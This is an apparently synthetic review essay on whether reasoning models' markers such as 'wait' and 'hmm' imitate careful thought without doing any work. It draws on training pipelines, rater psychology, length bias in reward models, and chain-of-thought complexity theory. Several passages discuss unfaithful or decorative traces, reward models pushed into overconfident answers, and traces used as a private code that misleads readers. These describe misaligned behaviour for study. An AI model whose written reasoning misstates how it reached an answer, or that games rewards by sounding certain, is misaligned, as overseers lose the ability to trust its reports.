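# Whether language models imitate the style of careful reasoning without its function

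## What the hypothesis claims and what would test it

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many recent ones, called reasoning models, write out working before they answer a question. This text, called the trace or chain of thought, often reads like a careful person thinking aloud. It contains deliberation markers, which are words and phrases that signal reconsidering, checking or doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "let me double-check" and "on the other hand".

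One hypothesis is that models learned these phrases from human text, where long deliberation signals care, and produce them whether or not they help. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) comes close to stating this. It suggests that human-sounding traces may imitate "cultural routines" in the training data, and that a written "hmm" is poor evidence that the model uses it as a person would. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes carrying out a process from merely displaying it, and calls the mere display "cosmetic deliberation". Neither paper defends the strongest form of the hypothesis. The first accepts that models often answer better after writing a trace, and the second holds that written reasoning helps models solve tasks that are too hard to solve without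 it.

### How a model comes to write a trace

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, most of it by human authors, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, stress that this teaches a model to simulate the reasoning patterns in human texts, with no separate aim of teaching it to reason. Still, to predict human text well, a model has to learn both when people write "wait" and what they tend to write after it. Human text may contain few examples of this, though, because finished papers and published code rarely record failed attempts,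 as Richardson and colleagues observe. The examples are presumably in places like transcripts and forum threads.

Pretraining often ends with a stage on selected data called mid-training, although *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. The data usually lean towards code, mathematics and worked instructions, and may include traces from other models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually open account of how the Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training another 100 billion, which deliberately included thinking traces. To make some of these traces, the developers prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with tasks that call for backtracking, self-evaluation and similar skills. A base model, which has gone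 through these stages but no later tuning, may therefore have learned to write "wait" from text produced by people or by other models.

Fine-tuning on traces trains a model to reproduce complete traces that another model wrote. This is usually called distillation when the other model, the teacher, is stronger. Open projects have used from about 10,000 to more than a million examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the thinking version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.3 million traces by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The student learns to predict a teacher's "wait" like any other token, whether or not it helped the teacher reach a correct answer.

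In training on human preferences, people compare answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they would prefer. Its scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes the language model more likely to produce highly scored answers. If people treat visible deliberation as a sign of care, this training can reward answers for looking careful.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses no human judge. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inherited, Not Invented* that the model samples its own solutions to problems with checkable answers and is rewarded only for the final answer. Kambhampati and colleagues add that the method behind DeepSeek-R1 spreads this reward evenly over the tokens that led up to the answer, so an idle "wait" in a successful trace gets as much credit as the decisive calculation. The same "wait" is penalized in failed traces, and over many samples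 the two effects should roughly cancel. In principle, then, outcome reward makes helpful markers more common and has no consistent effect on markers that do nothing.

Developers sometimes repeat these stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026) summarises the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1 as a small round of fine-tuning on selected long reasoning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the resulting model, then reinforcement learning again. A phrase introduced at one stage can persist through the later ones, and examining only the finished model will not show which stage introduced it.

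### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis bundles three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Origin: the markers come from human text, either directly or through another model that learned them there.
- Overproduction: the markers appear where they bring no benefit.
- Lack of function: the markers do no work in reaching the answer.

A model could have learned to write "wait" entirely from human text and still use it well every time. It could also use such markers effectively on hard problems but add unnecessary ones on easy problems. The overproduction claim would then be true and the lack-of-function claim false. Even a marker that doesn't affect the answer may be useful, because it may show a reader where the model is unsure.

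Discussions of the subject tend to conflate where a model's reasoning style comes from with whether it works as reasoning. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) uses the term "formalistic long-time thinking" for small models that copy a large model's reasoning patterns without taking in the logic, so the term covers both the style's origin and its failure to function. The first reports of an "aha moment" during reinforcement learning made the opposite pair of claims, that reward had brought out the phrase and that the phrase showed real re-evaluation. Since either origin could occur with or without the function, there are four possibilities.

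| | The marker helps the model reach the answer | The marker does nothing for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model learned it by imitating text** | A borrowed habit that works: the model copied the checking along with the words | The hypothesis in its full form: the model copied only the look of care |
| **It arose under reward for correct answers** | A discovered tool: traces with the marker succeeded more often because of it | A by-product: the phrase happened to sit in successful traces and spread with them |

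The top left cell matters most because people can easily overlook that imitated reasoning may still be useful. A model predicts each token from the preceding text, including its own output. In human writing, "wait" often comes just before a correction, so a model that has learned this pattern will give a correction a higher probability after writing "wait" than it would without the word. If the model can also do the arithmetic needed to find the error, the copied habit helps it correct the mistake.

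### An example: 91 and Paris

Here are two invented traces. Asked "Is 91 prime?", a model writes that 91 is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, so it looks prime. It then writes, "Wait, 7 × 13 = 91. It is not prime." Asked "What is the capital of France?", the same model writes, "Paris. Wait, let me double-check. Yes, the capital is Paris."

If the origin claim is right, both instances of "wait" come from one habit the model learned from its training data, and a version trained without text that shows this habit should write neither. That version would not necessarily miss the 7.

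The overproduction claim predicts that needless double-checks like the one in the second trace are routine, because how often markers appear depends only weakly, or not at all, on the risk of error. The claim would hold even if the first "wait" were entirely useful.

The first trace offers a real test of the claim that the careful style has no function. If the claim is right, the model would have answered "not prime" anyway, perhaps because it had settled on that answer before writing that 91 looks prime. Blocking the "wait" and the check after it would then leave the answer the same. The rival view predicts that more runs would end in "prime". Both views predict no change for the Paris question, so easy questions are a poor test of function.

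A real correction and a staged one look identical in a transcript, so reading the 91 trace more closely cannot show which one it contains. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) states that whether a model needs its trace "cannot be read off transcripts alone". Testing this requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

It also matters what the experimenter alters. A model that can't write "wait" might write "But 7 × 13 = 91" instead and do just as well. To separate the word from the act of checking, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, block a list of marker words and look for checks that still occur without them. Their list includes "hmm" and "oops" but also "I", "let" and "using". It is much broader than the set of revision words that Kou and colleagues count, so figures from the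 two studies are not directly comparable.

Other researchers study whole steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative when it appears useful but has almost no causal effect on the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, also consider the trace as a whole. They use the term scaffolding for cases where the trace raises accuracy even though no single step in it matters. A check can therefore affect the answer even if the word that signals it does not, and a trace can do so even if none of its steps does individually.

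### Redundancy, unfaithfulness and length

Checking can improve a model's accuracy even when most checks change nothing. Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic questions and gets its first attempt wrong on 10. It then checks every answer, corrects 8 of the 10 errors and never spoils a correct result, so accuracy rises from 90 to 98 per cent. The other 92 checks change nothing, and anyone who deleted the check from one of those traces would conclude that it had no use. The average gain from a check is the chance of an error multiplied by the chance of correcting it, here 0.1 × 0.8. For the capital of France, the chance of an error is close to zero, which is why the second "wait" in the example counts as overproduction.

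A fair test of function therefore has to include cases where something is wrong. Kou and colleagues give a model two copies of a half-finished solution, one with a planted arithmetic error, and record whether a revision marker appears within the next two sentences. A marker that appears more often after the error carries information about it, whereas one that appears equally often in both copies does not. Whether the model then repairs the mistake has to be checked separately. A step can also be redundant because it duplicates a nearby step. If a trace contains 7 × 13 = 91 twice, deleting one copy changes nothing, although the model could be using either copy to reach its answer.

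Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the process that produced the answer. There is no agreed way to pin this down, as *RFEval* (2026) notes, and researchers have to make do with behavioural stand-ins. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, offer one of the fuller definitions, with four requirements:

- Causal relevance: altering a step would alter the answer.
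- Causal dependence: the answer rests on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps meet the normal standards of correct reasoning. Barez and colleagues hold this one more loosely, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

On this definition a decorative step is also unfaithful, because it fails the first requirement, but unfaithful reasoning is not always decorative. For example, if the question about 91 came with a hint to try dividing by 7, the model might do so at once, find 13 and never mention the hint. The trace would be incomplete, and therefore unfaithful, but the model would still have used the division to reach its answer.

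Length is a poor measure of the style of careful reasoning, because a long trace may just contain a long calculation and a short one can be full of second thoughts. Length can also distort experiments. Yu and colleagues, for example, stopped every trace at 4,096 tokens. Under a fixed limit like this, if blocking the markers makes traces shorter, accuracy may rise only because more traces reach an answer before the limit.

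### What each kind of evidence can test

No single kind of study can test all three claims. A model's training history can show where a phrase came from, but that doesn't settle whether the phrase helps the model reason. Experiments on finished traces can test whether it helps, but they can't identify its source.

| Kind of evidence | Claims it can test | A result that would count against the hypothesis |
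|---|---|---|
| Studies of human judgement and ratings | Origin, in part: whether people read deliberation as care and reward it | People see no sign of care in visible deliberation, or rate it lower when the answers are equally good |
| Theory | None alone; it limits what is possible for origin and function | A sound argument that no model could learn the style of revision without learning to revise |
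| Training histories | Origin | Markers become common under outcome reward in models whose training data lacked them |
| Training experiments | Origin and function | Models learn less when experimenters strip the markers, or scramble the content, of the traces they train on |
| Observed traces | Overproduction | Markers are rare on easy questions and grow more frequent as the risk of error rises |
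| Interventions on traces | Function | Blocking a marker and its check lowers accuracy, above all where the first attempt was wrong |
| Internal states | Function | Readings of the model's internal activity show the answer still open at the marker and changing after it |
| Open-ended tasks, such as advice | Overproduction and function, without an answer key | Deliberation changes the advice, and informed judges who see only the advice prefer the result |

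## Why visible deliberation reads as care, and how ratings pass that on to models

People who rate a model's answers cannot watch it work, so they may judge how careful it was from how the answer reads. If they reward visible deliberation, training on their ratings could teach a model to show deliberation even where this brings no benefit. A model can also learn the style by imitating human text, which rarely records the deliberation behind it. Psychologists have studied whether people take signs of effort as signs of quality, but mostly with art, websites and forecasts, not AI answers.

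### Effort as a sign of quality

The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge something's quality by how much work went into it. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger et al., 2004) tested this in three experiments by varying how long participants thought a piece had taken to make. In one, people read a poem and heard that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who heard 18 hours rated the poem more favourably and thought it was worth more money. In another, people judged two paintings. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. Participants tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on effort about as much as novices did.

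The remaining experiment is the most relevant to AI. Participants rated a piece of medieval armour from a sharp or blurred image, after being told that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on it. The higher figure raised ratings more when the image was blurred. Someone rating a long proof or a piece of medical advice may also rely on signs of effort, because they can't easily tell whether the answer is good.

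In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) found the effect again for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment gave mixed results. They did not retest the armour, so their replication does not settle whether people rely on effort more when quality is hard to see.

The effect also depends on what people believe about the task. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from high effort. Effort may even lower a work's ratings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, asked undergraduates to rate everyday drawings and reported an "effort-derogation effect". By analogy, "let me double-check" could impress a rater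 who thinks good answers take work and put off one who thinks a capable system should already know the answer.

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, studied a situation closer to watching a model reason. They ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites and found that people could prefer a site that signalled it was working on their request to one that returned identical results instantly. A visible trace also shows work as it happens, so the finding suggests that a trace can raise the perceived value of an answer without improving it. However, a trace may also contain errors that lower a reader's opinion of the answer, while a website's progress display gives users little to check.

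### What people infer from a slow answer

Taking a long time is another sign of effort, though an ambiguous one. A witness who is slow to identify a suspect may seem careful or unsure. Words like "wait" and "hmm" can likewise suggest diligence or reveal that the writer doubts the answer.

People may also judge a slow machine differently from a slow person. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, ran seven studies with 1,928 participants. Participants judged a person's prediction more accurate if it had taken longer, but they judged an algorithm's slow prediction less accurate and were less willing to rely on it. Efendić and colleagues explain that people take effort as a sign of quality in human predictions because they think prediction is hard for humans, but not in algorithmic ones because they think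 it is easy for algorithms. This alone would explain why slowness doesn't make an algorithm's prediction seem more accurate, but not why it makes the prediction seem less accurate.

Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) had in mind important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. People may see these decisions as hard even for a machine, which would fit Efendić and colleagues' explanation. For today's AI systems, Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who equate longer response times with higher quality may trust slow systems too much.

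All these studies concern silent delays, but a trace gives readers something to look at while they wait. Because the text resembles human thought, readers might judge the model as they would a slow person, which would favour it. Or they might judge it as they would a machine and take its second thoughts as a sign that it is struggling. The studies don't show which of these happens.

### Feigned second thoughts

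Orators knew long ago that reconsidering in public can be persuasive. They used a figure of speech called epanorthosis, in which a speaker corrects something just said by strengthening it, softening it or taking it back. Cicero used it against Catiline, who was accused of plotting against Rome: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) points to a passage on pretending to regret one's words by Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric. The pretence makes a speech seem simple and unprepared, so the judge is less likely to suspect calculation. The orator gains credibility by showing second thoughts he never had, and the hypothesis is that a model can similarly write "wait" without reconsidering.

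Boggia argues that language models overuse an emphatic form of the figure, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." To measure this, Boggia counted "not X but Y" phrases in texts by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude and in human texts from seven genres. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal questions and answers, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. The other five genres showed no significant difference.

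These results are tentative. Boggia notes that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for running seven tests. Many of the human speeches were also at least a century old, so part of the gap may come from changes in fashion.

Even if both differences are real, they concern the use of "not X but Y", which sounds confident, while the habit at issue here is the use of words like "wait" and "hmm", which express doubt. Boggia treats "Wait, that's not right" in a trace as a separate case that can improve the answer. Boggia attributes the overuse of "not X but Y" mainly to training with human ratings, arguing that raters like answers that sound confident and committed. Boggia presents this as an inference and did not compare models before and after such training. If it is correct, ratings might make models show less doubt in their answers.

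### From ratings to rewards

In training on human preferences, the second model that learns to predict raters' choices is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score R, and developers commonly relate the scores to the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

During the reinforcement learning that follows, a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the model it started as. If training reaches its optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and a larger β means a stronger penalty.

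In this way, a small preference among raters can greatly increase how often a model deliberates visibly. Suppose that raters choose the more deliberative of two equally good answers 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that captures this exactly scores the deliberative answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. At the optimum, the odds of a deliberative answer rise by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1/β, which is about 58 if β is 0.1. A model that deliberated visibly on 20 per cent of questions would then do so on 94 per cent. Actual training may stop well short of this, but nothing in the procedure keeps the increase in proportion to the raters' preference.

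Ratings directly affect only the text that raters or the reward model can see. If developers score only the final answer, ratings can change the reasoning trace only indirectly, for instance when a habit carries over from the answer. Ratings are therefore a more plausible explanation for deliberation in ordinary chatbot answers than in the long traces of reasoning models, which owe much to the outcome-based reinforcement learning described earlier.

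### Length, the best-studied case

Researchers have traced a preference for length through this whole process. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) uses 3,200 pairs of answers from *OpenAssistant*, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the rest the two differed by fewer than 10 words. Excluding those near-ties, raters preferred the longer answer in about 64 per cent of pairs.

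In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how such preferences affect a model. They trained versions of Llama-7B, a small model from early 2023, on three datasets. Only WebGPT contained direct judgements by human raters. Stack's preferences were inferred from upvotes on a technical question site, and RLCD consisted of pairs of answers that a model generated from prompts designed to make one better than the other.

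| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after it | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the rise in reward that length did not explain | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
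| Win rate against the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, so the higher scores had come almost entirely from longer answers. The answers more than doubled in length, although raters had preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time.

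Most of this exaggeration seems to have arisen in the reward models. Their confidence was low on most pairs, and where it was high, they had usually scored the longer answer higher, in many cases wrongly. Removing the imbalance from the training data did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT it eliminated the link between length and reward but left the reward model barely better than chance at predicting human choices, and on RLCD most of the link remained.

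In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer scored 1 − |length/L − 1|, so the reward was highest at a target length L. Models trained this way beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned reward, as the last two rows of the table show. OpenAI models judged the answers in place of human raters, and the researchers acknowledge that these judges may themselves favour length.

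Still, length alone did not win the comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, the result averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons. The model rewarded for length wrote shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, and won 56 per cent. They hypothesise that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to write more descriptively. A crude reward can therefore change a model's style in ways nobody specified. More visible deliberation could be one of these changes, but the experiment did not measure it.

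Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined why a judge might favour long answers by having GPT-4 compare answers to 805 instructions. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times, or filled by GPT-4 with broad, unrelated details, lost to the original more often than it won. They conclude that length helps mainly because longer answers contain more information. If so, an empty "let me double-check" after "Paris" should gain little from such a judge, since it adds almost no information.

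### What happens when developers penalise length

Developers can counter a bias towards length by penalising every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can replace one bias with another. They trained a small Llama model under no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong one, repeating each run four times. Under the strong penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct.

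The penalty caused these changes, because training on the same reward model without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same with the penalty, so a developer who tested only that would have seen shorter answers and no loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model, no longer able to gain reward by writing more, gained it by sounding more certain. They note that penalising length discourages hedging and that reward models treat the absence of hedging as confidence.

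Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a test on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether such a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The test has to include what the model writes after training on the corrected reward. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind and found that none reported enough to establish success.

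The amount of deliberation a finished model shows may therefore be a poor guide to what raters like. Every hedge and double-check adds tokens, so a length penalty discourages useful and useless ones alike. A model may also hedge more or less because of explicit instructions from its developers. The loss of accuracy on TriviaQA does not show that the missing hedges had been helping, since Lamparth and colleagues did not test the removed text separately.

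### The missing test

Raters' preference for longer answers doesn't show that they prefer visible deliberation. A longer answer may contain more facts, more examples or a clearer explanation, and raters could reward any of these while disliking second thoughts. To test whether raters reward markers of deliberation, an experimenter would have to vary those markers while keeping the answer's length and correctness the same.

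Such an experiment could start from a correct answer to "Is 91 prime?" and produce three versions of equal length. The first would say "let me double-check" and then multiply 7 by 13, the second would follow the same words with an empty reassurance, and the third would show only the multiplication. The experimenter would prepare matching versions of a wrong answer and ask raters to choose between them without knowing which was which. Raters who preferred the empty reassurance to the plain multiplication would be rewarding the look of care, while raters who preferred both versions with the multiplication would be rewarding the check itself.

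None of the experiments on preferences and rewards described above holds an answer's content fixed and varies only its deliberation markers. Hu and colleagues come closest. They asked GPT-4 for answers based on sound reasoning while keeping the amount of information roughly constant, and these answers were preferred more often. But the instruction may have improved the reasoning as well as its appearance. Kruger and colleagues held the work fixed in their poem experiment and varied only the sign of effort, but they used a number of hours rather than a deliberation marker.

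Even the direction of any effect is uncertain. Raters would push a model to write "wait" more often if they took it as a sign of care, and less often if they took it as a sign of doubt. In the second case the word would become rare, by the same arithmetic that turns a 60 per cent preference into a near-universal habit.

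## Theoretical arguments on whether imitated reasoning can be real reasoning

Some theorists argue that language models do not reason because of how they learn, though a habit learned by imitation can still be useful. Others have proved that on certain problems a model can't do well unless it uses the content of its reasoning trace to compute the answer. Both groups can be right, because the first is mostly asking what counts as reasoning and the second what the text contributes to a computation.

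### The case that a trace is only imitation

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, argue that asking a model to think step by step constrains it to imitate the form of reasoning. The instruction makes the model more likely to produce text like the worked explanations in its training data. The model writes these steps before its answer, so the answer's probability depends on them as well as on the question and the instruction. On their account, the steps come from learned correlations rather than a logical analysis of the problem.

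They set five criteria for "true reasoning": combining known rules in new ways, manipulating abstract symbols, understanding cause and effect, staying logically consistent, and generalising to problems with a new structure. They suggest that a model might add three-digit numbers by copying the carrying steps it has seen, but would probably fail at arithmetic in an unfamiliar symbolic system. They predict that models will do poorly on problems with a new structure, but report no experiments.

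Even if this prediction were right, the trace would still help determine the answer. A model that has only copied the procedure for carrying digits still needs the carried digit to get the next column right, and Shao and Cheng's own formula includes the steps as a factor in the answer. At most, their argument shows that the model fails a demanding definition of reasoning.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from definitions of reasoning, which mostly describe it as thinking in a logical and systematic way. Højer treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a fixed rule κ that assigns every context x a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next token. If the model is logical, rewording x without changing its logic should barely change the distribution, and κ(y | x) should be close to 1 when y follows from x by a rule of logic. Next-token training enforces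 neither property, so Højer attributes any consistency to regularities in the data and proposes calling the process "inference" in the statistical sense.

The Markov description does little on its own to rule out reasoning. A computer running a theorem prover in finite memory also moves from state to state by a fixed rule, and its proofs are still logical. Højer's argument therefore depends on models lacking a guarantee of consistency, which people also lack. Højer also accepts that longer traces improve benchmark results, partly because a trace lets a model compute more. The objection is to the word "reasoning" and doesn't show that the text lacks a function.

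### Why some problems need a trace

Current language models are transformers, networks that produce each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. A longer input lets the network do more computation in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps that can build on one another in a single pass, because it adds no layers. Writing a token and reading it back allows more of these successive steps, because the result of one pass becomes an input to the next.

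Suppose a model is given a series of rearrangements of five cups and has to say where each cup ends up. If it writes a trace, it can record the arrangement after every move. Without a trace, it could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about seven rounds for 128 moves. A long enough series will need more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform.

Complexity theory makes this precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority. Earlier work had placed transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a trace of t(n) tokens adds:

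TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with a trace of length t(n). TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with the given order of steps and memory, respectively. For the left-hand side, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that simulates the Turing machine. Each token records what one step of the machine changed, and the transformer looks back through these records to recover what the next step needs.

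| Length of trace | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results assume that the transformer's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the total length. The simulation also needs idealised attention, which spreads its weight equally over the best-matching positions. Each position must attend only to earlier ones, and the usual normalisation step must be slightly generalised. The claim that a trace of length proportional to n adds power depends on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class that contains the cups problem. Merrill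 and Sabharwal stress that their constructions show what a transformer can express, and that training might not produce such a transformer.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes fixed precision, with rounding after every operation. This makes a transformer with no trace, or a trace of only about log n tokens, even weaker. It can't compute whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With a trace of T tokens, and internal vectors whose size grows as log n, it can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing one gate's output per token. The proof allows a different transformer for each input length, whereas a trained model uses the same one for all lengths.

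Li and colleagues also trained small transformers. When composing rearrangements of five items, transformers that wrote no trace mostly scored about 20 per cent, no better than guessing. To test whether a trace might help only by providing more detailed training data, the team trained other transformers to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. On the three tasks thought to need serial work, the transformers that read their results back did better, by a wide margin when they had few layers. Performance on modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, depended much less on the trace.

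### Whether a shallow imitation could write the same trace

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, ask what a trained transformer can do without the content of its trace. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. If an experimenter replaces a finished trace with text that doesn't depend on what the trace contained, accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

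Their second theorem bears directly on imitation. Imagine a program that imitates a model's traces but writes each one in a fixed number of passes, without building token on token. Let η measure how far its traces differ from the model's own, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Then:

accuracy of the model − ceiling of the task ≤ η

In one version of the cups problem, only 60 arrangements are possible, and the ceiling on a shallow circuit's accuracy is essentially chance, 1/60. This result also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem exactly. If a model always answers correctly, any shallow imitation of its traces must have an η of about 59/60 or more. A system therefore has to carry out the calculation to imitate correct traces closely on this problem.

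He and colleagues confirmed the prediction with small transformers. With a trace, the models solved every length up to 128 moves. Without the trace's content, their accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, about the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Other models, trained further with outcome-based reinforcement learning, scored 71 to 80 per cent with the trace and about chance without it. Transformers that had never learned to write a trace could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

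Erasing the reasoning trace lowered larger open models' scores on mathematics benchmarks by 52 to 82 percentage points. This loss doesn't show that every step mattered, because the benchmarks' ceilings are unknown and a finished trace normally contains the answer. Qwen3-32B answered 33 per cent of a set of competition problems correctly with only the first half of its traces. The answer already appeared in that half for 38 per cent of the problems.

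These theorems refute the idea that an imitated trace can never contribute to a computation, but they don't show that the word "wait" contributes anything. In the cups problem, the model computes the answer by writing out the arrangements, and it could add "wait" after each one without changing the result. The theorems also concern problems that grow without limit, whereas a model can name the capital of France in a single pass. They don't prove that a model must learn to revise in order to learn the style of revision, which would be the theoretical result most damaging to the hypothesis.

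### A trace as stored state

A reasoning trace can also help a model compute its answer without describing that computation. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. An onlooker might misread the board, because it holds only what the writer needs in order to continue, possibly in a private code. In symbols, S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k), where M is the model, S_k is all the text so far, and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. The model carries nothing from one cycle to the next that it couldn't recompute from this text.

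Levy and colleagues illustrate the point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs the earlier numbers, but a reader can't tell from them how it calculated 42. Another program could add 10 to everything it stores, write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 at the end. It would be just as accurate, but its written numbers would mislead anyone who took them at face value. Similarly, a model might use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a code for something else.

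The Catalan programs are invented, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human language may push models towards using words in their ordinary sense, because a private code would take extra computation. There is some evidence that a trace need not consist of words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes training models to use reserved tokens with no ordinary meaning as their trace.

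The most useful part of this view for the hypothesis is that a state's function includes its later effects. A "wait" that makes a correction more likely has a function even if no internal state of the model represented a problem before the word appeared. In that case, the trace would be misleading as a report of doubt but would still help the model reach the right answer.

### What meaningless tokens can do

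Experimenters can separate the effect of a reasoning trace's content from the effect of its length by putting filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots have no meaning, but the model computes activations at each one that later positions can use. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel without adding any sequential steps.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list summed to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. It reached 100 per cent accuracy with a string of dots between the list and the answer, and failed without them. The dots can help because different positions can add different pairs at the same time, and the next layer can look for a matching third item. But the transformer learned to use the dots only after also training on written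 traces that split the problem into independent sums. It didn't learn from traces in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do in human reasoning.

Filler also has strict limits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies how transformers determine whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. An idealised transformer that attends to one position at a time can do this with a written trace proportional in length to the input. If the trace contained only dots, its length would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

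Filler tokens did not help early commercial models, but they do help some recent ones. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, answering competition mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, improved from 45 to 51 per cent. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger gains on systems of equations, from 31 to 61 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent for Kimi K2. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. The large Qwen 3 model they tested gained only slightly on a letter puzzle and not at all on addition.

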